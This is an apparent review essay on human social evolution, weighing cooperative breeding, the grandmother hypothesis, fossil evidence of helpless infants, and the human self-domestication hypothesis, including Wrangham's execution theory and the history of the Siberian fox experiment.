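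In the group service test, experimenters put food on a sliding board outside the enclosure. An animal can pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but it can't get the food itself because the board slides back when it lets go of the handle. The whole group is present, so the experimenters don't choose who helps whom. Control sessions show whether the animals pull simply because they like pulling.

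Species differed greatly in proactive prosociality, and the best predictor by a wide margin was how much care the young receive from animals other than the mother. Humans were as prosocial as their level of shared care predicted. In 2016, *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* called this the most convincing evidence for the hypothesis so far.

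It is good evidence, but the same bird paper points out that, apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample were callitrichids, the family of marmosets and tamarins. Closely related species inherit many traits together, so these species provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, and something else about the family might explain their generosity. A comparison among primates also can't adequately test Tomasello's rival idea that people became generous by foraging together. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* notes that cooperative hunting and foraging are too rare among primates to include easily in a statistical model.

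In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) analysed 49 common marmosets and found that groups with more female helpers were less tolerant and less generous. Male helpers became more prosocial with age or experience of rearing infants, but female helpers did not. Burkart's explanation, that females have more ambivalent reasons for helping, is plausible, and it means that having many helpers doesn't by itself make a group generous.

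### Grandmothers and buried food

None of this explains why one ape began to share child care when the others did not. Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, attributes this to a change in the available food plants. As the African climate became drier and more seasonal, forests retreated and plants that store water and starch underground spread. Adults can dig up these tubers, but small children aren't strong enough. Young apes in the forest can pick fruit and leaves for themselves, but ancestral children in the new habitats still needed someone to feed them after weaning.

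Hawkes, James O'Connell and their colleagues observed the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania. A mother's foraging usually supported her children until she had a newborn, and then their grandmother provided food for the older ones. Under the grandmother hypothesis, which Hawkes (2023) explains in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, this help lets a mother wean earlier and conceive sooner. Women who age a little more slowly can help for longer and leave more descendants, so lifespans grow, although the age at which women stop bearing children stays the same.

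Peter Kim's computer simulation of the process started with a population that lived and aged like chimpanzees. At first, fewer than 1% of the carers were grandmothers. That was enough for longevity to evolve into the human range, with about a third of the adult females past childbearing. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that human longevity actually evolved this way.

Hawkes rejects the older idea that meat from fathers made large families possible. Hadza men rarely succeed in killing big game, and hunters in general give much of their catch to the wider community. Not everyone agrees with Hawkes, and there is plenty of evidence that fathers and older siblings help. In Hrdy's account, infants face the same problem whoever feeds them.

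Female primates are commonly fascinated by other females' babies, but mothers usually stop them from helping by refusing to let go. The simulation in Hawkes's account therefore assumes no change in what carers want. In it, more children need help than there are grandmothers to help them, so a child who is good at getting attention has an advantage. If Hawkes is right, selection on infants might explain human sociability without the special motive that Burkart attributes to adults.

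Her account also predicts that social skill should appear early in humans, even though they mature slowly in most respects, because it would have saved lives in infancy. Hawkes found the evidence mixed. A study of gene activity in the brains of humans, chimpanzees and macaques found many genes that switch on later in humans than in chimpanzees and fewer that switch on earlier. It reported little difference between the two species just after birth. But the white matter that connects the front of the brain to other regions grows faster in human infants than in chimpanzee infants.

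### Why would helpers make anyone cleverer?

In 2015 the biologist Alex Thornton and the psychologist Katherine McAuliffe argued in *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* that there was no good reason to expect shared care to favour better social cognition or larger brains, and no clear evidence that it had. Burkart and van Schaik replied in 2016. Thornton, McAuliffe and four co-authors responded the same year in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*.

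Much of the exchange is about what the hypothesis claims. Burkart and van Schaik had sometimes written of wolves' "adaptations to cooperative breeding", as though raising young together demanded special intelligence. In their 2016 reply, they agreed with the critics that it poses no distinct cognitive challenge. They argued instead that it makes animals more tolerant and generous, which lets them use the abilities they already have, and that under some conditions it also allows brains to grow. Thornton and colleagues describe this as a concession, although Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik had already written in 2009 that cooperative breeders had no obvious need for greater skills. The hypothesis's defenders had not kept to that position consistently.

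Critics of this milder version reply that removing an obstacle does not create a benefit. If helpers save a mother energy, she could use it to have larger-brained offspring, to have more offspring, or to live longer, and the hypothesis does not explain why it should go to brains. Callitrichids seem to have used it to have more offspring, since they have the highest reproductive output of any primates and small brains for their size. They have had time to evolve larger brains, because their line separated from that of their nearest independently breeding relatives 20 to 22 million years ago, whereas humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago. In one large group of songbirds, cooperative breeding goes back about 30 million years and has no link with brain size.

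Thornton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to teaching. Meerkats and banded mongooses both breed cooperatively. Meerkats eat scorpions, which are dangerous and hard to catch, and adults teach pups to handle them. Banded mongooses eat mostly slow-moving insects and other small prey, and there is no good evidence that they teach. Because both species share care of their young, the difference comes from what the young need to learn.

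They also doubt that the generosity seen in the laboratory means much. A paper that Burkart herself co-wrote reports that wild callitrichids give food almost entirely to the young, usually because the young beg or grab, and that the owners of the food often resist. An experiment in which adults give to other adults unasked may therefore measure something that hardly ever happens in nature.

Finally, the critics object that the definitions shift. In many monogamous species only the father helps the mother, which counts as allomaternal care but not as cooperative breeding. Evidence linking allomaternal care to larger brains in some mammals could therefore reflect help from fathers rather than cooperative breeding, and the link does not hold among primates. The same question applies to the group service experiment, in which allomaternal care was the best predictor.

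The objection about brains seems to me to refute the simple claim that cooperative breeding makes species brainier. It is weaker against the 2009 claim that a generous motive had unusual effects when added to an ape's understanding. Marmosets lack the understanding and chimpanzees lack the motive, so neither can refute it. But the claim is also very hard to test, because only one lineage has ever combined the two. Thornton and colleagues asked for a mathematical model with stated assumptions, and modellers have since simulated cooperative breeding.

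Hawkes's 2023 paper offers an explanation that does not depend on where the spare energy went. Barbara Finlay and her colleagues found that the size of a mammal's brain closely follows how long the brain takes to develop. A sequence of brain-building events that takes about 30 days in a mouse takes 1,000 in a human. If grandmothers' help favoured longer lives and slower growth, larger brains would have been a by-product, without selection having to favour brains over babies. Shared care would then explain when the developing brain was exposed to social life, because early weaning put human infants among many people while their brains were still very immature.

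### Why the skills appear so early

By 2017 Tomasello had partly changed his mind about another explanation, the interdependence hypothesis. He and his colleagues had proposed that shared intentionality evolved among adults who had to forage together to eat. On this account, people who hunted or gathered in partnership needed joint goals and a way to coordinate, and nobody would work again with partners who took the food for themselves. They thought this process began around two million years ago, and that a later stage, when groups developed shared conventions and norms, began about 150,000 years ago.

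Hawkes had asked why babies have the skills if they served adult foragers. Tomasello first answered that adult skills take time to develop. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) concede that this answer was inadequate, because children have the skills many years before they would need them for foraging. Human babies smile at people from a distance at about six weeks. From about two months they take turns with adults, exchanging looks and sounds as if in conversation. At around nine months they begin to share attention to outside things, looking at both an object and the other person to share an interest in the object. Ape infants never do this.

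Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera suggest that infants' early smiles and exchanges served to secure care, as Hrdy says. Attachment, which primates inherited from much older ancestors, already kept infants near a protector, but infants lacked a way to appeal to somebody several steps away who had other children to look after.

But they argue that the need to win over carers can't explain languages, norms and institutions, which solve problems that adults face. They therefore combine the theories. Skills that helped infants attract carers "migrated up", meaning that individuals kept them to a later age, when they proved useful for working together. Skills that helped adult foragers "migrated down", because children who developed them sooner had more practice. Shared infant care and foraging would also have supported each other, since a mother with help could forage more productively and share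 what she brought back with the helpers.

The combined account is sensible and explains more of the facts than either of the two accounts it joins. But it is hard to find a fact that would count against it, because a skill supports one half if it appears early and the other half if it appears late. Hawkes would still ask which came first, and points out that natural selection cannot prepare infants for a cultural life that does not yet exist. In a later book, Tomasello called Hrdy and Hawkes's answer "compelling", but Hawkes objects that the same book also treats slow human growth as an adaptation to a culture that must already have existed.

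### Birds join the test

Critics had complained that the evidence came from primates, so researchers ran similar experiments on birds. The results lean towards the hypothesis but don't settle it. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020) lists azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively, among the animals that have shown prosocial tendencies, and ravens among those that have not. The hypothesis predicts both results. But the paper also lists meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, which are cooperative breeders, among the animals that have not shown these tendencies. African grey parrots and rats have each passed at least one test, though neither is a standard example of a cooperative breeder.

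In 2025 researchers gave four parrot species the same standardised test of generosity. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* finds cautious support for cooperative breeding as a cause of generosity. It also finds support for social tolerance, which the self-domestication hypothesis emphasises, and for dependence on particular companions, which Tomasello's hypothesis emphasises. The experiment could hardly separate the three explanations, because it covered only four species and the sex ratio, kinship and ages within each group may have affected the results.

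### Helpless newborns a million years ago

Evidence about living animals can't show when the change happened in human ancestors. Recent arguments about dates have focused on how helpless infants are, because a baby that can't cling to its mother is much harder for her to look after alone.

Biologists call newborns that are helpless at birth altricial. Human newborns have about 30% of their adult brain mass, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues explain in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) that how early human birth is depends on the measure. Based on brain mass, humans are born seven months earlier than expected for a great ape. A model based on body size, brain size and way of life gives two months. A comparison of hundreds of developmental landmarks finds human newborns about as mature as other apes' newborns, except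 that they are much slower to start moving about.

Burkart and colleagues ask what started the combination of large brains, helpless babies and shared care. They argue against upright walking, which narrowed the birth canal, because human ancestors walked upright millions of years before their infants' brains began to develop in the human way. They also argue against the idea that natural selection favoured early birth because it gives the brain more to learn from. If that were so, premature babies should do well, but in a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born earlier had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers allowed for illness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a birth that goes wrong today is a poor stand-in for a slightly shorter pregnancy that evolved over thousands of generations.

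They propose shared care. Larger brains take longer to grow, which slows reproduction, and a population that reproduces too slowly dies out. With helpers, mothers could bear children more often and avoid this. This addresses the 2016 criticism by narrowing the role of shared care, which now only has to make large brains sustainable in a lineage that already had some other use for them, rather than favour them itself.

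In July 2026 a team led by Yousuke Kaifu, an anthropologist at the University of Tokyo, published evidence that infant helplessness is old. In 2007 Kaifu had noticed that the skull of a *Homo floresiensis* skeleton, from a very small extinct human species in Indonesia, was lopsided. A hospital clinician recognised the cause as flat head syndrome, which modern babies develop when they lie the same way too often, because their skull bones are soft and their necks are too weak to turn the head. Some of the distortion can last into adulthood, so an adult fossil can preserve a sign of how the individual lived as a baby.

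The team compared scans of 123 healthy living infants, 385 Japanese skulls from roughly the past thousand years, 996 skulls of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, five of *Homo erectus* and the one *Homo floresiensis*. The ape skulls were all fairly symmetrical, while the human skulls and the fossils varied much more, according to the University of Tokyo's *Archaic human parents also had a hard time raising kids* (2026). Kaifu concludes that both extinct species had helpless newborns. He thinks the trait arose before their common ancestor, more than a million years ago, and infers that a mother could hardly have protected such a baby from large predators by herself.

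The inference of helplessness is persuasive, although it rests on only six fossils. It also agrees with *A neonatal perspective on Homo erectus brain growth* (Cofran and DeSilva, 2015), which used simulations of brain growth and the skull of a roughly one-year-old child from Mojokerto, Java, to argue that *Homo erectus* newborns were already helpless at least a million years ago.

The million-year date depends on the assumption that two species with helpless infants inherited the trait from a shared ancestor. The fossils are much younger. The *Homo floresiensis* skeleton is more than 50,000 years old, and some of the *Homo erectus* skulls, those from Ngandong in Java, are among the youngest known, at a little over 100,000 years. If helplessness evolved separately in each species, these fossils are not evidence that infants were helpless a million years ago.

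It is harder to infer shared care from helpless babies. A lopsided head shows that a baby had a weak neck and was usually kept in the same position, but not who held the baby or who fed its mother. Marmoset infants have many helpers even though they can cling to their carriers, so shared care does not require helplessness. A mother with a helpless baby might also have managed with one reliable partner, which is not cooperative breeding by the usual definition. The skulls also do not show whether helplessness or shared care came first. Burkart and colleagues think that helpers allowed babies to become more helpless, but helplessness might equally have made mothers look for help.

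More surprisingly, *Homo floresiensis* appears to have borne helpless young, although its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's. The usual explanation for helpless infants is that big-brained babies must be born early to fit through the birth canal, which would not apply to this species. Kaifu concludes that demanding infants were part of human history and not just a result of large brains. Another possibility is that the species shrank from a larger-brained ancestor and kept that ancestor's pattern of birth.

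Teeth and bones may give more direct evidence of helpers. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth*, a review from January 2026, notes that mothers can wean earlier and bear children faster when other group members provide solid food. Fossils showing that infants stopped nursing earlier than expected for a primate of their size would therefore suggest that others were feeding them.

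## The case for human self-domestication, 2014 to 2019

Shared care may explain why people are generous with food and children, but it does less to explain why men who hardly know each other can usually share a room without fighting. By 2012, supporters of self-domestication had applied their idea to dogs and bonobos, and over the next few years they made the case for people. They first had to explain why a calmer temperament would change an animal's face, because fossils preserve the shape of a face but not temperament. They also had to explain why aggressive men would have left fewer children, and they disagreed about the reason.

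### Why tame animals might have floppy ears

Charles Darwin described the shared traits of domestic mammals in 1868 and suggested that better food and gentler living conditions had caused them. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, reject this explanation because domestic animals that return to the wild keep their small brains for up to 40 generations. They also doubt a proposal from Trut's group that one network of genes controls all the traits. Such a network would be larger than any that biologists know, and mutations that disturbed it early in development should do more harm than they seem to do in the tame foxes.

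Their own explanation is the neural crest hypothesis. The neural crest is a group of cells along the top edge of the neural tube, the part of an early embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. These cells travel through the body and turn into many tissues, including pigment cells, much of the skull and jaws, most of each tooth, cartilage in the ears, and the core of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline. Wilkins and colleagues think that selection for tameness leaves these tissues short of cells, in the following way:

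1. Breeders keep the animals that react least to people. An animal's alarm depends partly on its adrenal glands and on the nerves that prepare the body to fight or flee, and crest cells help to build both.
2. Animals with a mild shortage of crest cells therefore tend to be calmer, and breeding from calm animals spreads the gene variants that cause the shortage.
3. These variants affect crest cells all over the body, so other tissues run short too.
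4. Skin that pigment cells fail to reach grows white fur, often on the paws, belly or tail tip, far from where the cells set out. Jaws that start with fewer cells grow shorter and carry smaller teeth. Ears with too little cartilage flop.

Weaker adrenal glands also take longer to mature, which would explain why tame fox kits become fearful later than ordinary ones. Wilkins and colleagues report a similar difference between wolves, which become fearful at about six weeks, and dogs, which become fearful at four to ten months. A dog that meets no people before then remains fearful for life.

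Some of the best evidence comes from human disorders. In Treacher Collins syndrome, a fault in one copy of a gene leaves the embryo with too few neural crest cells in the face, and patients have small jaws, missing or deformed teeth and malformed ears. People with Waardenburg syndrome often have a white forelock. Patients with Mowat-Wilson syndrome have narrow jaws and, according to their doctors, smile a great deal. These conditions show that a shortage of crest cells can produce much of the domestication syndrome, but they are serious illnesses and domestic animals are healthy. Wilkins and colleagues therefore expect dozens of genes to be involved, each with a small effect. If wild populations already carry variants of these genes, breeders don't have to wait for new mutations, which would explain why the Siberian foxes changed so quickly.

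The hypothesis has gaps, and its proponents admit some of them. They have no direct explanation for curly tails. Brains shrink by about 35% in domestic pigs but by only 2% in the tame foxes. The best-known hormonal change in the foxes is a fall in corticosteroids, which come from the outer layer of the adrenal gland. Crest cells influence that layer's development, but it does not grow from them, so the link between tameness and the crest is less direct than the four steps suggest.

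Wilkins and colleagues did say what would prove them wrong. Crest cells from a domestic chicken, for example, should be less active than normal when a researcher transplants them into the embryo of a wild junglefowl. If crest cells developed and worked normally in domestic animals, or if none of the genes behind tameness in rats and foxes had anything to do with the crest, the hypothesis would fail. (Critics have since questioned both the crest explanation and the syndrome itself.)

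### Shorter faces and smaller brows

If tameness leaves marks on the skull, fossils can show whether humans became tamer. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) builds on a 2003 paper by Helen Leach, who listed four signs archaeologists use to recognise a domestic animal: a smaller body, a shorter face with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes, and a smaller braincase. *Homo sapiens* has all four, although its braincase shrank only near the end of the last ice age and researchers dispute what that means. The oldest known fossils of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges.

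Cieri, Churchill and colleagues (2014), in *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity*, measured how human faces changed after 80,000 years ago. A surge of testosterone at puberty enlarges the brow ridges and lengthens the upper face, so they predicted that both would shrink as people became more tolerant. Hare, who took part in the study, reports that the team compared 13 skulls from before 80,000 years ago, 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago, and more than 1,300 from the last 10,000 years. On an index of how far the brow projects, the oldest group scored 1.5 standard deviations above the middle group and up to 3 above the recent ones. A standard deviation measures the typical spread within a group, so 3 is a very large difference. Faces also became much shorter over the same period. They are shortest in recent hunter-gatherers and slightly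 longer in farmers.

The direction of the change is clear, but the comparison includes only 13 skulls from before 80,000 years ago. Inferring hormonal changes from faces is also uncertain. The University of Utah's *Did lower testosterone help civilize humanity* notes that bones can't show whether people had less testosterone or fewer receptors for it. The link from hormones to behaviour relies on evidence from living men, among whom those with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive.

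Cieri and colleagues asked why art, ornaments and fast-changing tools became common only after about 80,000 years ago, when human brains had reached roughly their modern size hundreds of thousands of years ago. One explanation is that populations grew denser, so more people could copy and improve one another's inventions. But crowding also increases competition, and Cieri and colleagues argued that people had to become more tolerant first, or they would have fought instead of learning from each other.

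Wrangham places the start of self-domestication more than 200,000 years earlier, at the origin of the species. He thinks the process began early and later sped up, in which case both dates could be right. But a theory that fits either date is harder to test against the fossils.

### Genes in common with dogs and cattle

When a useful gene variant spreads quickly through a population, it leaves a recognisable pattern in the surrounding DNA. In *Self-domestication in Homo sapiens*, Theofanopoulou, Gastaldon and colleagues (2017) compared two lists of genes drawn from earlier studies that had searched for such patterns. One list had 742 genes that seemed to have been under selection in modern humans after they split from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. The other had 691 genes that seemed to have been under selection in dogs, cats, horses or cattle. The lists shared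 41 genes. Two random lists of these sizes, drawn from the roughly 19,500 genes in a mammal, would share about 26 on average, and would share 41 or more about once in 300 tries.

The researchers sensibly checked their result against wild species. The human genes did not overlap significantly with those under selection in wolves or European bison, the wild relatives of dogs and cattle. The domestic animals' genes also did not overlap significantly with those under selection in chimpanzees, gorillas or orangutans.

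The result is still modest. Perhaps 26 of the 41 shared genes are coincidences, and the list alone doesn't identify them. Dogs and cattle each shared significantly more genes with humans than chance would predict, but cats and horses did not. None of the 41 was shared by humans and all four animals. Some of the shared genes, such as BRAF, affect the neural crest, but so do a great many others. Breeders have also selected cattle for milk and meat and horses for work, so the genes they share with humans may not be related to temperament.

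### BAZ1B and Williams syndrome

Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, went beyond listing genes and ran an experiment. People with Williams syndrome are missing one of the usual two copies of 28 neighbouring genes. They tend to be very friendly and slow to react aggressively, and they have distinctive small facial features. People with an extra copy of the same genes have facial features that differ in the opposite direction. One of the 28, BAZ1B, controls the activity of other genes and was already on Wilkins and colleagues' list of genes that influence the neural crest.

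The team grew neural crest cells from the stem cells of four people with Williams syndrome, three with the extra copy and four with neither condition. They then reduced BAZ1B's activity by about 40% or 70% and looked at what changed.

- The activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with that of BAZ1B, among them genes that affect the shape of the face.
- Crest cells formed more slowly when BAZ1B was less active, and more of them died.
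- The researchers scratched a gap in a layer of cells and timed how long the cells took to move in and fill it. With less BAZ1B, cells from people with the extra copy took longer. Cells from people with Williams syndrome filled the gap faster.

Finally, Zanella and colleagues compared modern human DNA with that of Neanderthals and Denisovans. In modern humans, changes in the DNA that controls gene activity were unusually common at BAZ1B and the genes it influences. They concluded that they had provided the first empirical validation of human self-domestication. The university's press release, *First experimental genetic evidence of the human self-domestication hypothesis* (2019), went further and described the gene network as absent from the Neanderthal genome. Neanderthals also had BAZ1B, but it was regulated differently.

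The experiment is good evidence that BAZ1B influences the cells that build the face, and it makes the gene a plausible contributor to the difference between our faces and Neanderthals'. It is much weaker evidence about temperament, because friendliness can't be measured in cultured cells, and the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome may come from other genes in the missing stretch. Researchers have linked relatives of one of those genes, GTF2I, to unusual sociability in dogs and foxes. BAZ1B also attaches to about 40% of the genes active in crest cells, so a gene that changed in human evolution has a fair chance of being among its targets.

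Two proponents of the neural crest hypothesis were cautious. According to Chiu's Chinese-language news report on the study, *基因證據指早期人類曾自我馴化 變得攻擊性較低、合作性增強*, Wrangham warned against making too much of one gene when many may be involved, and Fitch doubted that human self-domestication and animal domestication are really alike.

### Friendliness toward one's own group

The skulls and genes don't show why calmer people were more successful. In Hare's version of the theory, they succeeded because they were better at getting along and cooperating with members of their own group. Hare adds that dogs and tame foxes are calm because they react less strongly, whereas humans are also good at holding back the reactions they do have.

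Hare attributes this self-control to larger brains. In a study led by Evan MacLean, more than 550 animals of 36 species took two tests. In one, they had to reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing straight at it. In the other, they had to search where they had just seen food hidden instead of where it had been before. Species with larger brains did better, and among primates brain size explained up to 70% of the variation in scores. The complexity of a species' social life explained none of it, which counts against Dunbar's view that the demands of group life drive brain growth.

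In Hare's account, tolerance improves thinking mainly by letting people learn from more people. Someone who can sit beside a stranger and watch them make a tool will pick up techniques that a more nervous or hostile person never sees, and over generations the group accumulates these techniques. Calm may also help people consider what others are thinking. Hare cites a brain-imaging study of women playing a competitive game. After an opponent provoked them, those who startled easily showed the least activity in the regions people use to think about other minds. This is a difference between individuals today, so it shows at most that the proposed mechanism is possible.

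Hare also expects self-domestication to make childhood development start earlier and end later, as domestication did in the foxes. Wobber and colleagues tested about two dozen bonobos and chimpanzees, and a similar number of children, every year from the age of two to four. By four the children were close to perfect on tasks that needed cooperation and communication, while the apes had hardly improved. The brain regions that support self-control keep maturing until the mid-twenties. But Hawkes's grandmother hypothesis also predicts early social skills, so the children's results don't favour Hare's hypothesis over Hawkes's.

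Friendliness within a group can come with hostility toward outsiders. Men who received oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, were three times as likely to give money to their group instead of keeping it. They were also less likely to cooperate with outsiders who threatened the group. Hare concludes that the same selection made people both kinder and crueller, so even if the theory is right, it does not predict goodwill toward everyone.

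Self-domestication also doesn't explain why human brains became large. Hare points out that selection for friendliness has only ever been associated with smaller brains, and suggests that something else, such as selection for bigger bodies, started the growth of human brains. The hypothesis is therefore about how people came to use their intelligence together, and much of that intelligence needs another explanation.

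### What stopped the bullies?

Wrangham objects to accounts like this because friendliness is an advantage only if something restrains the unfriendly. In most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the top male wins his position by beating the others in one-on-one fights, and he fathers more young than they do. If human ancestors lived this way, strong, quick-tempered men would have kept winning. Wrangham therefore requires any explanation to show why the best fighters stopped having the advantage, and to apply to *Homo sapiens* but not to other human species, which lack the signs of domestication. The 2019 review tests nine explanations against these requirements.

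| Explanation | Proposed effect | Wrangham's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Group selection on genes | Groups of cooperators outlast groups of selfish people | Chimpanzee groups differ genetically about as much, and kill neighbours about as often, yet chimpanzees stayed fierce |
| Selection among group cultures | Groups with cooperative norms spread | Such norms may not have existed 300,000 years ago, and warlike societies are more violent within too |
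| Women's choice of mates | Women prefer gentler men | A violent man can coerce women |
| Choice of work partners | Nobody forages with a selfish man | A violent man can take the food that others find |
| Self-control | Larger brains restrain impulses | A self-controlled bully still gains by attacking challengers |
| Cooperative breeding | Shared care favours tolerance | Its supporters date it to nearly two million years ago, in other human species too |
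| Population density | Crowding favours tolerance | Early populations were apparently sparse, and crowding doesn't reliably calm primates |
| Lethal weapons | Weaker men can safely kill a stronger one | Other human species had spears at least 400,000 years ago |
| Language-based conspiracy | Weaker men can plan a killing together | Nobody knows when language became good enough |

Wrangham judges that only the last explanation meets both requirements, but he gives several of the others smaller roles. Selection among cultures could have spread the practice of executing bullies from group to group, and weapons would have made the killing easier. Once bullies were rare, women could choose gentler husbands and foragers could shun selfish partners, which would have added to the effect.

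The objection to partner choice is strong, and it applies to Tomasello's theory that people became cooperative because they had to forage together. As Wrangham says, a male lion eats what the females kill. I find the comparison between weapons and language less fair. Archaeologists can dig up spears and show that weapons came too early, but language leaves no such trace, so Wrangham can suppose that it arrived at the right time and in the right species. Researchers still dispute whether Neanderthals could talk much as we do.

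### How planned killing could reduce impulsive killing

Wrangham's execution hypothesis builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Mobile hunter-gatherers generally have no dominant male. When a man tries to become one, the others mock him, then criticise him, then shun him, and may kill him if nothing else works. Anthropologists have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent, and bullies are common victims. Darwin had noticed that such deaths could select against aggression. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (2020) quotes his remark that "violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end".

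Wrangham explains how killing people could make a species less violent by distinguishing reactive from proactive aggression. In his account, the victim is a man who flies into a rage at any challenge. His killers are calm and choose a moment when he can't fight back, so they run almost no risk. Each killing removes some of the genes that favour a hot temper. Over many generations reactive aggression declines, while the capacity for planned violence remains or even grows.

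The argument works only if selection can change one kind of aggression without the other. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that breeders can produce rats with strong proactive and weak reactive aggression. In cats, nerve signals involved in one kind of aggression suppress the other, according to an interview with Wrangham in The Ecologist, *The evolution of human aggression*. Both findings support the premise, but neither shows what happened in people.

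Chimpanzees are a problem for the hypothesis because they sometimes kill males of their own group, and Boehm thought they could deliberately get rid of a despot. If killing despots tames a species, chimpanzees should be tamer than they are. Wrangham replies that a chimpanzee can't tell another whom it wants dead, find out whether the other agrees, or arrange to meet later and do it. In his 2021 restatement, *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham accepts that the ability to kill a dominant male is not enough by itself to explain the human case.

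In Wrangham's account, tolerance arose because the weak cooperated to defeat their rivals, so his hypothesis does not fit neatly on the cooperative side of the dispute over human intelligence. The conspirators have a joint goal in Tomasello's sense and must trust one another with a dangerous secret. But they are also forming an alliance to destroy a rival, as clever primates do under the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

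### Did language or tolerance come first?

Theofanopoulou and colleagues suggest that self-domestication helped language to evolve. Their best example is the Bengalese finch, a domestic form of the white-rumped munia whose song is more complex than its wild ancestor's. Females of both kinds prefer the more complex song. Perhaps people who felt less threatened by one another could likewise have longer and more playful exchanges, and their languages became richer as a result.

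Wrangham's theory requires some language to have come before self-domestication, because men can't plan an execution without it. In the proposed feedback loop, language became good enough for conspiracy for some unrelated reason, executions then made people more tolerant, and tolerant people talked more and developed better language. Wrangham concedes that if language improved greatly only after self-domestication had begun, as Hare has suggested, something other than executions must have started the process. The theory's first step remains unexplained, because nobody knows why language reached the necessary level in only one lineage.

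### Could executions have worked fast enough?

Biologists estimate how quickly selection changes a trait with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next, and S is the difference between the average of those who become parents and the average of everyone. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. Wrangham does not give values for executions, so the numbers below are assumptions to show how the equation works.

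Suppose that reactive aggression follows a bell curve, and that the 2% most reactive males die before they have any children. Those males are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. Without them, the average of the surviving males falls by 0.02 × 2.42 / 0.98, or about 0.05 standard deviations. No women die, and every child has one mother and one father, so S is half of that, about −0.025. Suppose also that heritability is 0.4, close to the 35% that Trut estimated for the foxes' defensive reactions. Then

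R = 0.4 × (−0.025) = −0.01.

The average falls by about 0.01 standard deviations a generation, so a fall of one standard deviation takes roughly 100 generations, or 2,500 years at 25 years a generation.

At this rate, reactive aggression would fall by about 120 standard deviations over 300,000 years, which is absurd, so executions must have been rarer or something must have worked against their effect. Even if only one male in 500 was executed, the average would fall by three standard deviations in about 60,000 years. Over such a long time, almost any steady selection pressure is enough to produce a change this large, including a slight preference among women for gentler men, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer Wrangham's explanation to its rivals.

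Assuming that the victims die childless also favors the hypothesis. By the time a group agrees to kill a dominant man, he may already have more children than anyone else, in which case his death does much less to spread genes for a calmer temperament.

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Wrangham says it is impossible to calculate how often people executed one another in the distant past or how strong the selection was. He points instead to the lack, in human societies, of the kind of dominant male who rules other primate groups by fighting. This fits the execution hypothesis, but it would also fit any other explanation in which bullies were at a disadvantage.

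## Tests of self-domestication, 2020 to 2026

By 2019 the case for human self-domestication drew on foxes, bonobos, fossil skulls and a handful of genes. Researchers have since gone back over each kind of evidence, and most of it now looks weaker. How much this hurts the theory depends on which part of it they tested, because its supporters usually make three claims together:

- The syndrome claim is that selection for tameness brings other changes with it, such as white patches and shorter faces.
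- The temper claim is that humans have less reactive aggression than their ancestors had.
- The cognition claim is that this loss made people better at learning from one another, communicating and working together.

Humans could have become calmer even if there is no domestication syndrome. In that case, a short face would not be evidence of a calm temper, and the claim that humans became calmer would need evidence other than skulls. Even if they did become calmer, that might not have improved their thinking. If they did not, calmness can't have improved their thinking, though it might still have helped dogs and foxes think.

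### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

The Siberian foxes were the best evidence for the syndrome claim, because their breeders selected for tameness alone and recorded what else changed. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the animals' ancestry to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Most foxes would not breed in captivity, and mothers often ate their young, until Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton gave theirs large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. They opened the first fox farm in 1887. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. All 24 of the experiment's foxes that researchers tested carried Canadian types of maternally inherited DNA, which supports this ancestry.

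When Belyaev began in 1959, people had been breeding the foxes' ancestors for about 70 years. The Canadian farmers had bred for white markings and other unusual coats. Their foxes were also very friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one in his arms. The Siberian foxes changed so fast partly because Belyaev was choosing among differences that already existed. His experiments on other species fit this explanation. Rats that had lived near people changed their behaviour within 13 generations, but few wild river otters would breed in captivity, and that experiment ended.

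Lord and colleagues proposed three requirements for any trait that is said to come with tameness. The trait should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness starts. It should be more common in the selected animals than in others. Within the selected population, the tamest individuals should be the most likely to have it.

| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes | Present on Canadian farms? |
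|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | No record |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |
| Longer breeding season | 16% | Not given | Yes |

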